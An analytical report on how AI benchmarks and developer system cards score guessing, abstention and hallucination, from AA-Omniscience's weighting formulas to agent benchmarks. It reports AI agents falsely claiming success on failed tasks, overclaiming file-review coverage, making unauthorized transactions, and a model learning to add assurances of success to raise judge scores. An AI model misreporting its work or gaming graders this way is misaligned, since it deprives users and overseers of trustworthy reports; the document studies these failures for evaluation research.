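Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the new questions, so that developers can test their own models, and keeps the rest private. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so the public sample gives developers a reliable estimate of the full score. The company calculated these figures at launch, so they don't yet show whether the public questions will leak into training data. If later models do noticeably better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage will be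 the likely cause.

### Its weight in the Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten benchmarks. Developers and business buyers watch Artificial Analysis's rankings closely, according to VentureBeat. In January 2026, version 4.0 of the Index added AA-Omniscience, which penalizes guessing, and dropped MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that rewards it. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro because leading models had become so good at the older tests that the scores no longer distinguished them, not because of its scoring rule.

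The Index counts accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) as two separate components instead of using the net score. VentureBeat reported the components' earlier weights, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced new ones in June.

| Index version | In use | Accuracy | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June to September 2026 | 8% | 4% |
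| 4.2 and 4.3 | September to October 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | Since October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

The benchmark's total weight in the Index has grown from 12.5% to 15%, but accuracy has counted twice as much as avoiding hallucination since June. That change in weighting made the Index more favorable to guessing than it was in January.

### What the weights reward

To calculate the threshold for answering under the current weights, let a be a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate on a benchmark of N questions. Suppose the model answers one question that it would otherwise have left blank.

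If the answer is right, accuracy rises by 1/N, which adds 0.10/N to the Index on a scale from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate rises too, because the same number of wrong answers now makes up a larger share of a smaller pool of responses that were not correct. That pool contains N(1 − a) responses, so the rate goes up by about h/(N(1 − a)). Multiplied by N, the net gain from a right answer is

0.10 − 0.05h/(1 − a)

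If the answer is wrong, accuracy stays the same and the hallucination rate goes up by 1/(N(1 − a)). Multiplied by N, the loss is

0.05/(1 − a)

With probability p of being right, answering raises the expected total when p times the gain exceeds (1 − p) times the loss. This simplifies to

p > 0.05 / (0.10(1 − a) + 0.05(1 − h)) = 1/(3 − 2a − h)

At a = h = 0.5, the threshold is about 67%, the same as with a penalty of two points per wrong answer. With the equal weights of version 4.0, the same steps give a threshold of 1/(2 − a − h). The net score has a threshold of 50% for every model.

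| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Threshold, version 4.0 | Threshold since version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 56% | 37% |
| 30% | 50% | 83% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | Never answer | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | Never answer | 91% |
| 70% | 70% | Never answer | Never answer |

Oddly, the confidence threshold for answering rises with a model's accuracy. The company calculates the hallucination rate from fewer responses when a model is more accurate, so each further mistake raises the rate more. At 37% confidence, a weak, cautious model should answer, while a strong one should leave the question blank.

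"Never answer" means that filling in another blank would lower the model's expected total even if it were certain of the answer. Under the current weights, this happens when 0.05h/(1 − a) is greater than 0.10, or h > 2(1 − a). For example, a model with 60 right answers, 36 wrong ones and 4 blanks has a hallucination rate of 36/40, or 90%. It earns 6.0 points for accuracy and 0.5 for non-hallucination, 6.5 in all. If it turns one blank into a right answer, its accuracy rises to 61%, but its hallucination rate rises to 36/39, or 92.3%. Its total falls to 6.48, with 6.1 points for accuracy and about 0.38 for non-hallucination.

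Real models have been in this range. Under version 4.0, the condition was h > 1 − a. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best net score in January 2026, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, far above its limit of 46%. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost exactly at its limit, with a hallucination rate of 58% and a limit of 57%. The current weights make the problem rarer. On version 1.1, the most accurate model is Claude Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. These figures imply that about 22% of its answers are wrong and that its hallucination rate is about 69%, slightly above its limit of 64%.

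The effect is tiny for any one question and occurs only when a right answer replaces a blank. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one always raises the total, so a developer never loses points by teaching a model facts it used to get wrong.

The comparison with a model that never answers is more troubling. Such a model gets full credit for non-hallucination, which is now 5 of the 15 points. A model that answers everything has a hallucination rate of 100%, so it needs more than 50% accuracy to do better. Under the equal weights of version 4.0, it could not do better unless every answer was right. With 99% of its answers right, it would have earned 6.19 points, while the model that never answers would have earned 6.25. The net score would have given these two models 98 and 0, respectively.

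The weight for non-hallucination gives developers a modest but not negligible incentive. A developer now gains one Index point by lowering a model's hallucination rate by 20 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. In June, when the weight was 4%, the same gain required a reduction of 25 percentage points. At that time, one point separated Claude Opus 4.8, at 56, from GPT-5.5, at 55.

### A small model with a 1% hallucination rate

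The non-hallucination component can rank a small model above leading commercial ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard still listed MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, well below that of every leading commercial model.

The model achieved this by declining to answer the vast majority of questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reported in May that the model's net score was −1. With so few wrong answers, a net score of −1 means its accuracy must have been close to zero. Other models below two billion parameters mostly guessed and scored between −70 and −89.

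The company called abstaining the more honest posture, which is true compared with making up nearly every answer. But under the weights at the time, MiniCPM5-1B's 1% hallucination rate contributed about 6.2 of its 17.9 Index points. A model of similar size with a net score of −70 or lower could have earned at most 1.9 points from the same component. MiniCPM5-1B led the next model of its size by 7.4 points, and abstaining probably accounts for more than half of that lead.

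A user asked on the model's Hugging Face page how it could beat the largest commercial models, and whether it might be an almost ideal tool for retrieving knowledge. Someone apparently from OpenBMB replied that small models can get a high non-hallucination rate by often refusing to answer, and that readers should read that rate alongside accuracy and answer rate. The lab had left the result out of the model's description for that reason.

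Its successor, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the full set right, so about 28% of its attempts were right (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its net score was −12, even though its non-hallucination rate was 78%. At the weights used since September, it would earn about 4.7 points from the two components, slightly less than the 5 points a model would earn by never answering.

### Tests that still rank by accuracy

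Humanity's Last Exam comes closest to AA-Omniscience in what it records. Its prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark shows a calibration error based on those confidences, but ranks models by accuracy alone. The models in second and third place have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, and calibration errors of 20% and 51%.

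HLE's grading rules also treat abstention harshly. The judge marks a response without a final answer as wrong, and it records 100% confidence if the response doesn't state a confidence level. An "I don't know" with no stated confidence counts as a fully confident error, which worsens the model's measured calibration as well as its accuracy. A model can avoid the 100% default by stating a low confidence, but then it may as well guess with the same low confidence, since the guess might be right.

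HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 HLE questions, replaced HLE in the Intelligence Index in October 2026 with a weight of 10%. Half of its questions test knowledge and half test reasoning. Artificial Analysis uses the official prompt, which still tells models to state their confidence, but counts only right answers toward the Index. The "General" quarter of the Index thus gives 20 points for accuracy on two benchmarks and 5 for avoiding hallucination.

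On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the company's prompt requires the last line to name one of the listed options, so the format does not allow abstaining. If a reply lacks that line, a script searches the text for a letter. Taken literally, the script's last fallback rule would count the "I" in "I don't know" as a choice of option I. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options from A to J, option I would be correct about one time in ten. GPQA Diamond left the Index in September 2026, after MMLU-Pro.

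Google's researchers, who revised the original questions for SimpleQA Verified, reported an F-score, while Epoch AI reports accuracy on the benchmark using the guessing prompt described earlier. Google's FACTS leaderboard goes a little further toward separating errors from abstentions. Ravikumar, who refers to it by the name of its first author, Cheng, says it reports how often models hedge as well as how often they are right.

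Composite rankings mostly keep the scoring rules of the benchmarks they combine. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and has no rule of its own for abstentions. Stanford's HELM initially reported calibration alongside accuracy, but its later Capabilities leaderboard gives almost no credit for abstaining.

Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam on November 24, 2026, to measure reliability without a wrong-answer penalty. The test has 544 simple questions in 136 groups of four variants, and a model passes a group only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try but passed only 85.6% of the groups on average.

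Under this rule, lucky guesses are very unlikely to earn credit. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right would pass all four variants only once in 256 tries, even with a single attempt at each. But the rule doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't answer. One question asks for the colors of certain letters in a neon sign, and a model that says it can't make out the letters fails the question just as one that names the wrong colors does, so guessing still can't lower a model's score.

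Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, marks chatbots' answers by hand. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its team put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 of those questions. One of the five criteria, transparency, covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits. Marking by hand can deal with cases that a three-way grade misses. For example, several chatbots described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, when an answer with a caveat would have been better than a flat answer or a blank. Hand marking is laborious, which keeps the set of questions small.

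| Test | Main figure | Treatment of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Net score | 0, while a wrong answer loses 1 |
| HLE | Accuracy, with calibration error beside it | Same as wrong |
| HLE-Diamond | Accuracy | Same as wrong |
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | No such option |
| SimpleQA Verified, Google | F-score | Better than wrong |
| SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI | Accuracy | Same as wrong; prompt says to guess |
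| FACTS | Accuracy, with hedging rate beside it | Counted separately |
| HELM Capabilities | Average of five benchmarks | No credit on four, partial on one |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Composite of other benchmarks | Depends on the benchmark |
| Humanity's First Exam | Groups with every attempt right | Same as wrong |
| Full Fact | Human marks on five criteria | Can earn credit for transparency |

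### Why maintainers keep accuracy

No mainstream benchmark appears to have issued a version that states a penalty for wrong answers in the question. In September 2026, Ravikumar found that years of research on abstention had not reformed the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. Epoch AI's version of SimpleQA Verified tells models its scoring rule, but that rule does not penalize guessing. AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers but does not state the size of the penalty in the prompt.

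Maintainers have had chances to change the scoring rules. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which created HLE with Scale AI, released HLE-Diamond and a continually corrected edition called HLE-Rolling. It announced changes only to the questions, fixing errors and replacing easy items with harder ones, and HLE-Diamond kept the old prompt.

Artificial Analysis gives the clearest reasons for keeping accuracy in some form. Even on AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues report it so that readers can compare the results with other benchmarks and see how much knowledge a model has. These are good reasons to publish accuracy, but weaker reasons to rank models by it. Publishing it helps because a net score of zero could come from a model that answers half the questions correctly and half incorrectly, or from one that answers none.

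The company also thinks penalties suit some tasks better than others. Its launch announcement says that factual information "should never be made up", while attempts that may fail can be useful elsewhere, such as in writing new code. A user can often discover that a program is faulty by running it, but can't tell that a date is made up just by reading it. This reasoning would exempt much of the Intelligence Index from a penalty, but it doesn't explain why the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond has none.

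Scale Labs offers no argument for ranking HLE by accuracy, and even calls calibration error an important metric. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, stress that every question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", which makes it easy both to grade answers and to penalize wrong ones. The leaderboard already collects a confidence with each answer, so its maintainers could treat any answer below 50% confidence as a blank and publish a net score without rerunning any models.

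The difficulty of the questions may be a bigger obstacle, though the maintainers don't cite it. When HLE came out, the models that Scale Labs tested got less than 10% right. If they answered everything, their net scores were below −80, and a model that always abstained would have topped the table by a wide margin. Even now, only the top entry of the 55 on the leaderboard gets more than half the questions right, so all the others would score below zero if they answered every question. A ranking led by a model that never answers is hard to present as a measure of progress. Jackson and colleagues had a similar problem when always abstaining came fourth in their ranking.

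Ravikumar asks for four changes: scoring right, wrong and abstained responses separately, reporting how often models abstain, comparing models of similar capability, and publishing a calibration measure beside accuracy. AA-Omniscience makes the first change. Readers can estimate how often models abstain from its published figures, but not exactly, because some answers are partly right. HLE makes only the fourth change. Comparing models of similar capability would have helped readers interpret MiniCPM5-1B's 1% hallucination rate, which put it at the top of a list but is much less impressive given its near-zero accuracy.

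## Penalties in coding and agent benchmarks

Artificial Analysis deducts points only for wrong answers to factual questions, but Kalai and colleagues also wanted confidence targets in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench. In SWE-bench and most of the newer tests in the Intelligence Index, the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line before submitting its work. Some of these tests now give harmful or invented work a zero, which is no lower than the score for giving up.

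### Why a wrong patch scores the same as an honest failure

Each of SWE-bench's 2,294 problems gives the model a code repository and a description of a fault. The model writes a patch (a set of edits to the code), and the benchmark runs the project's tests on the result. The patch scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A patch that breaks the program, an empty patch and a message saying "I could not fix this" all score 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that this grading doesn't distinguish an incorrect patch from a response that expresses uncertainty.

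The incentive to guess is weaker on coding and agent benchmarks than on multiple-choice tests. Ravikumar notes that a random choice among listed options always has some chance of being right, while open-ended output earns points on average only if the model has some idea of the answer. But an agent with even a small chance of success still loses nothing by submitting.

Other agent benchmarks have the same gap. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a database test that compares only the final state of a table with the correct one. An agent that guesses a record's ID correctly scores the same as one that checks it first. The paper also cites the researchers behind HAL, an agent evaluation project, who noticed that a web agent scores zero whether it declines a task or leaks the user's credit card details.

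### What a penalized version would need

A penalized SWE-bench would need a way for the agent to abstain. It could treat an empty patch as an abstention, as *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) does after ignoring edits to comments, documentation or tests. That paper scores an abstention as correct if the issue was already resolved and incorrect if work remained.

However, agents often edit code that needs no changes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four models on code that had already been correctly fixed, so the right response was to do nothing. All four edited the working code in most of their 50 runs. Accepting empty patches would therefore probably change little unless the prompt or the training also encouraged agents to submit them.

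An empty patch also gives the user no explanation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks on which an agent should hold back. The agent passes if it refuses, asks for clarification or points out the problem, but fails if it silently does nothing. Agents silently did nothing in 17.8% of runs on those tasks. Giving full credit for silence would have raised one model's main score by 24.1 percentage points. A coding benchmark could likewise require a short statement that the problem is unsolved.

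The benchmark would also need a price for a bad patch. With a penalty of L = 1, an agent should submit only if its patch is more than 50% likely to pass. A fixed penalty treats a harmless failure and a destructive one alike, but the tests themselves can measure some of the damage. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) does this in a training reward that also counts partial work:

reward = λ₁ × (1 if every test passes, otherwise 0) + λ₂ × (share of failing tests fixed) + λ₃ × (share of passing tests that still pass)

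The three λs are weights. An empty patch scores λ₃ because it fixes nothing and breaks nothing. A patch that fixes nothing and breaks a tenth of the working tests scores 0.9λ₃, which is less than an empty patch. A wrong patch that breaks no tests scores the same as an empty one. A patch that fixes half of the failing tests scores more than either, even if the user's problem remains.

### What the zero-score rules penalize

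Three benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs take away all credit for certain faults, according to its methodology.

| Benchmark | How a task earns credit | What reduces the task to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal documents) | Share of three judges who find every criterion met | Any material hallucination |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Share of objectives completed | Any broken guardrail |
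| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source code) | Weighted score on a rubric | Any failed blocking check, or looking up the solution |

Harvey LAB-AA has 120 private tasks, such as writing a memo from a set of contracts. A hallucination here is a statement that contradicts the source documents, attributes content to them that they don't contain, or makes a specific claim about the case with no basis in them. It is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. One model lists possible hallucinations, and another reviews each one and can dismiss it. The check ignores citations to statutes and case law, so an invented precedent would not result in a zero score.

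Artificial Analysis added this check because Harvey, a legal AI company, found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* shows that meeting more of the criteria doesn't guarantee a high score.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
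| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

The zero for a hallucination often makes no difference, because a judge already gives no credit for a document that misses just one of a typical 55 criteria. Even without the hallucination check, the leading model could have scored only about 24%, so a hallucination would not have lowered its score in about three quarters of the judges' verdicts. The rule discourages inventing details that no criterion asks for, but it doesn't discourage guessing at a fact that a criterion requires, because an agent that leaves the fact out fails the criterion and scores zero anyway.

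AutomationBench-AA gives agents 657 tasks in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. Its guardrails are conditions that hold at the start of a task and must still hold at the end. For example, *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes checks that stop an agent from emailing everyone in a company to make sure of reaching the right person. At the launch in July 2026, every model broke guardrails, with rates from 0.46 to 1.26 violations per task (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing AutomationBench-AA*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives but scored 48.6%, so about a third of its completed work apparently earned no credit.

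Zapier, the automation company that created the benchmark, applies a stricter rule on its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which gives credit only if every check passes and uses partial credit only for diagnosis. Shepard and Salimans argue that businesses don't want partly completed workflows. Under this rule, an agent that emailed the whole company gets the same score as one that did most of the task and then stopped safely.

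FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that a blocking check covers anything that would make a maintainer reject the change, harmful or not, such as wrong behavior, poor performance or edits outside the task. In an example from the first version, a patch by Claude Opus 4.8 printed multi-line warnings correctly but used a new logging function for only the first line. The patch failed a blocking check because a later change to the function could have separated the lines.

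### Why a zero is not a penalty

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task, and any failure would be harmful.

| Scoring rule | Average score from trying | Score for giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.3 | 0 |
| Zero for a harmful attempt | 0.3 | 0 |
| Penalty L = 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 |
| Penalty L = 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | 0 |

The zero rule leaves the choice the same as under pass-or-fail scoring. Giving up is better only when the penalty exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 points.

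A score of zero for breaking a guardrail can still deter an agent that has earned partial credit. Suppose an agent on AutomationBench-AA has completed a share s of its objectives without breaking a guardrail. Its next action will either complete the rest, with probability q, or break a guardrail. The agent scores s if it stops and q on average if it continues, so it should continue only if q > s. With a 30% chance of finishing safely, it should stop if it has completed half the objectives but continue if it has completed none.

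The rule therefore sets a confidence threshold equal to the credit already earned. It protects work in progress but gives no reason to refuse a dangerous task at the start.

### Tools for giving up

Harvey LAB-AA, AA-Briefcase (long simulated business projects) and GDPval-AA (work from 44 occupations) give agents a tool to abandon a task and state a reason. The tool is meant for impossible tasks, such as those with missing files, and the prompts include the instruction "Do not use it to escape difficulty". An agent that could finish the work but doubts its result is therefore not supposed to use the tool.

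On Harvey LAB-AA, an abandoned task scores zero, the same as a document with a material hallucination. Artificial Analysis excludes abandoned tasks from the average number of hallucinations per task. A model could lower that average by abandoning tasks on which it would otherwise have invented facts, but this would not improve its main score.

AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA rank models by Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons. The published methodology doesn't specify how an abandoned task affects the rating. If it counts as a loss, an agent should always submit something, because even a poor submission can do no worse and might win. If the company drops the task from the comparisons, a model could raise its rating by abandoning tasks on which it would do worse than usual. GDPval-AA's prompt includes a warning that agents will fail if they don't submit through the finish tool,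 so abandoned tasks may count as losses there.

### Whether failed attempts are harmless

The main argument against penalties here is that a failed attempt does little harm when tests can reject a bad patch and the agent can try again. Jackson and colleagues gave the same reason for treating code differently from facts. In *Confident and Wrong*, counting the best of three attempts raised the share of problems solved from 65% to 74% for Claude and from 44% to 58% for GPT-5. A penalty that stopped agents from trying would lose those extra solutions.

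But a penalty can apply only to what an agent submits, not to its private attempts. Suppose an agent writes patches for 100 problems, of which 30 are right and 70 wrong. If it submits them all at L = 1, it scores −40. If it tests its own work, catches 50 of the wrong patches and reports those problems as unsolved, it submits 30 right patches and 20 wrong ones and scores +10. The agent attempts every problem in both cases, and scores higher in the second because it checks its work.

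The argument that failed attempts do little harm also depends on how much effort the user's checks take and how reliable they are. Rare unnoticed errors can outweigh a fair chance of success, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a working patch is worth 1 to the user and checking any patch takes effort worth 0.1. If the checks catch every error, an attempt with a 30% chance of success is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 on average. If they miss one bad patch in ten, and each missed patch does damage worth 5, the expected damage is 0.7 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.35, and the attempt is worth −0.15.

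Lu and colleagues warn that incomplete tests can accept wrong solutions. They cite experiments by the evaluator METR in which high-scoring models often wrote patches that human maintainers would have rejected. Cognition has an interest in this criticism because it is promoting its own benchmark as an improvement.

Agents also make failures harder to notice by reporting success. On AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans found that Opus reported success in 72% of its failed tasks, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. The benchmark grades only the final state of the software, so these false reports don't lower the models' scores. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that developers who hand off a task use the agent's report to decide what to review. The paper analyzed 339 false or unsupported claims from cases where a user challenged an agent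 and it conceded the error. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. Because the sample contains only errors that users caught, it doesn't show how often such claims occur.

### Scoring false claims of success

No prominent coding or agent benchmark appears to give a lower score for falsely claiming success than for admitting failure on the same task. *AgentAbstain* comes close, but it rewards an admission only on tasks where the agent should abstain.

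The data for such a score already exist. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and report what they had covered, then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

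The researchers classified the runs but didn't score them. The last two columns below show scores I calculated from those classes for five of the models, with 1 point for covering every file, 0 for admitting a gap and −1 for a misleading report. Each model had 100 runs.

| | All files covered | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | False claim of full review | Score, penalizing false claims only | Score, penalizing silence too |
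|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | +8 | +7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | +1 | −4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | +7 | −15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | +3 | +3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | +10 | −44 |

Grok-4.6 ranks first of the five models if only explicit false claims lose a point. It covered all the files least often, but it usually didn't mention the gap. If failing to mention a gap also loses a point, Grok-4.6 ranks last and Claude Opus 5 moves up to second. A benchmark that penalized only false claims would encourage agents to say less about their work, so it would need to require them to state what they left undone.

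It would also have to check that statement against the agent's actions. The paper on unfaithful work reports warns that a grader which accepts a report without checking it rewards the report instead of the work. It cites Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate.

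## What developers report and what they say they train for

Developers don't have to wait for leaderboards to change, because they run their own tests before a release, decide what goes into the system card and set their own training rewards. Anthropic has gone furthest in its reporting and has included a net score in its system cards since at least February 2026. OpenAI reported wrong answers and abstentions separately for GPT-5, but only errors for the hallucination test in its GPT-6 Astra card. In the factual tests they reported at releases, neither company appears to have told the model the penalty for a wrong answer.

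### Four degrees of uptake

| Degree | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Separate counts | Reports wrong answers and abstentions separately |
| Net score | Reports right answers minus wrong answers |
| Stated penalty | Tells the model the penalty during the test |
| Training statement | Says that training rewards abstention or penalizes errors |

A developer can reach these in any combination. It might train for abstention and still advertise only accuracy, for instance.

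Separate counts of right and wrong answers are more informative than a net score, because readers can use them to calculate the score under any penalty. An error rate alone doesn't count as any of the four, since a model that never answers has an error rate of zero. Publishing accuracy as well would solve the problem, but only if both figures came from the same questions.

Statements about training are the hardest to check because developers keep their reward functions private. A developer may say it wants a model to acknowledge uncertainty without saying that it rewards the model for doing so.

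### OpenAI

The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, gave separate counts. It is the source of the SimpleQA comparison in the first section, where gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and o4-mini on 1%.

The same card said that OpenAI trained the model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as ones that needed a broken browsing tool, and rewarded it for saying that it couldn't complete them. This rewards abstaining only in a narrow case, because OpenAI broke the tool and so knew in advance that the model should abstain, whereas the right reply to a question about an obscure birthday depends on whether the model would get the date right.

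OpenAI reported error rates for GPT-5.2 on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, down from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%. Padding a reply with safe facts lowers the rate per claim. If one of a reply's ten claims is false, adding ten true ones cuts the rate from 10% to 5% without removing the false claim. The rate per response is instead biased against longer replies, which have more chances to contain an error. Neither rate measures how often the model declined to answer.

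The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports one test. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

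The test can't show whether Astra knew more or abstained more. The choice of conversations may also favor newer models, because each conversation contains a mistake that an earlier model made. A new model that was wrong just as often overall would probably make some of its mistakes elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, lists only this test under hallucinations. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

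OpenAI does give credit for admitting failure in its tests of deception. In one, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't say so. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. A second test counts misleading reports about coding work, such as claims to have run checks that never happened. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI's later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes a test of this kind called "Blocker Deception".

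### Has OpenAI used an open rubric?

In the tests described above, the model is not told of any penalty for wrong answers. The Astra card describes a penalty for long answers to health questions. HealthBench grades each answer against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them, much as guessing can raise accuracy. OpenAI therefore deducts points for answers above 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones.

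On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work, the rate is 1.47 points per 500 characters. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction was

(3,185 − 2,000)/500 × 1.47 ≈ 3.5 points

and its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. On the original HealthBench, the adjustment changed the ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra led Astra by 58.7 to 56.9 on the raw scores, but Astra led by 58.3 to 57.0 after the adjustment.

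OpenAI publishes the raw score, the length-penalized score, and the formula, but it says the models' prompts contain no details of the penalty, which makes this a closed rubric. The reason for penalizing length is similar to the reason for penalizing guesses, since in both cases the raw score rewards something users may not want. OpenAI evidently accepts that a penalty can fix this, but it hasn't followed its own researchers' advice to tell the model about the penalty.

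The closest thing to an open rubric in the card is a written policy on actions, which covers when an agent should stop and ask the user for approval. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without the policy. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Users get the policy by default. The policy lists the situations that require approval, which is probably easier to follow than a threshold of 75%, and it contains no scoring rule. Still, the results show that an explicit instruction about when to hold back can greatly change what a model does.

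The card is vaguer about training. OpenAI says it used many varied examples to teach Astra to understand the Model Spec. Because the Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, this training may well have encouraged abstention. OpenAI also says its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. Neither statement establishes that training gives a factual error a lower reward than an abstention.

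OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives even less information about guessing. It opens with results on Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. These cover science, puzzles, mathematics, command-line work and business software, and none tests whether the model makes up facts.

### Anthropic

Anthropic gave factual questions their own section in the Claude Opus 4.5 card. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, it calls the net score "a primary metric" because the score rewards models that abstain instead of guessing.

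The company tested Opus 4.6 without web search on three sets of questions: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. The card charts the correct rate beside the net score, so readers can work out how often the model answered wrongly and how often it abstained. For example, if a model gets 45% right and has a net score of 20, it got 25% wrong and abstained on 30%. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it answers, had the highest net scores.

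More reasoning didn't always raise the model's net score. When Anthropic raised the effort setting, the model gave more right answers but also enough extra wrong ones to lower the score. On ECLeKTic, a set of questions in 12 languages, the high-effort version had the highest correct rate but a slightly lower net score than the version with extended thinking alone.

According to Fortune, OpenAI states in a disclaimer to its Astra announcement that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". On an accuracy benchmark, this means reporting the effort setting with the most right answers, even if it also gives the most wrong ones. A company could also publish the accuracy of one setting and the net score of another, even if no single setting available to customers achieves both.

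Anthropic also asked models about things that don't exist, such as made-up theories. Most of the training experiments described earlier left out such questions. Anthropic asked both directly, whether the thing exists, and indirectly, how people typically apply it. In the card, it calls a model dishonest if the model rejects the false premise when asked directly but accepts it when asked indirectly. A model that accepts the invented theory both times is mistaken but not dishonest, so the test mainly measures consistency. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored above 96%.

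In April 2026, Anthropic made the test harder for Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's card, reports honesty rates of 80% for Mythos Preview and 76% for Opus 4.6 on the harder version. On ECLeKTic, Mythos Preview was unsure on 55.2% of questions and wrong on 12.1%, which leaves 32.7% right and a net score (right minus wrong) of about 21. If each wrong answer lost three points (L = 3), it would score about −4, even though it abstained on more than half the questions.

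Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, continued the practice in September. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57 out of 100 on the public AA-Omniscience questions. (The score of 46 given earlier for Fable 5.1 is from the harder version that Artificial Analysis introduced in October.) The card charts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

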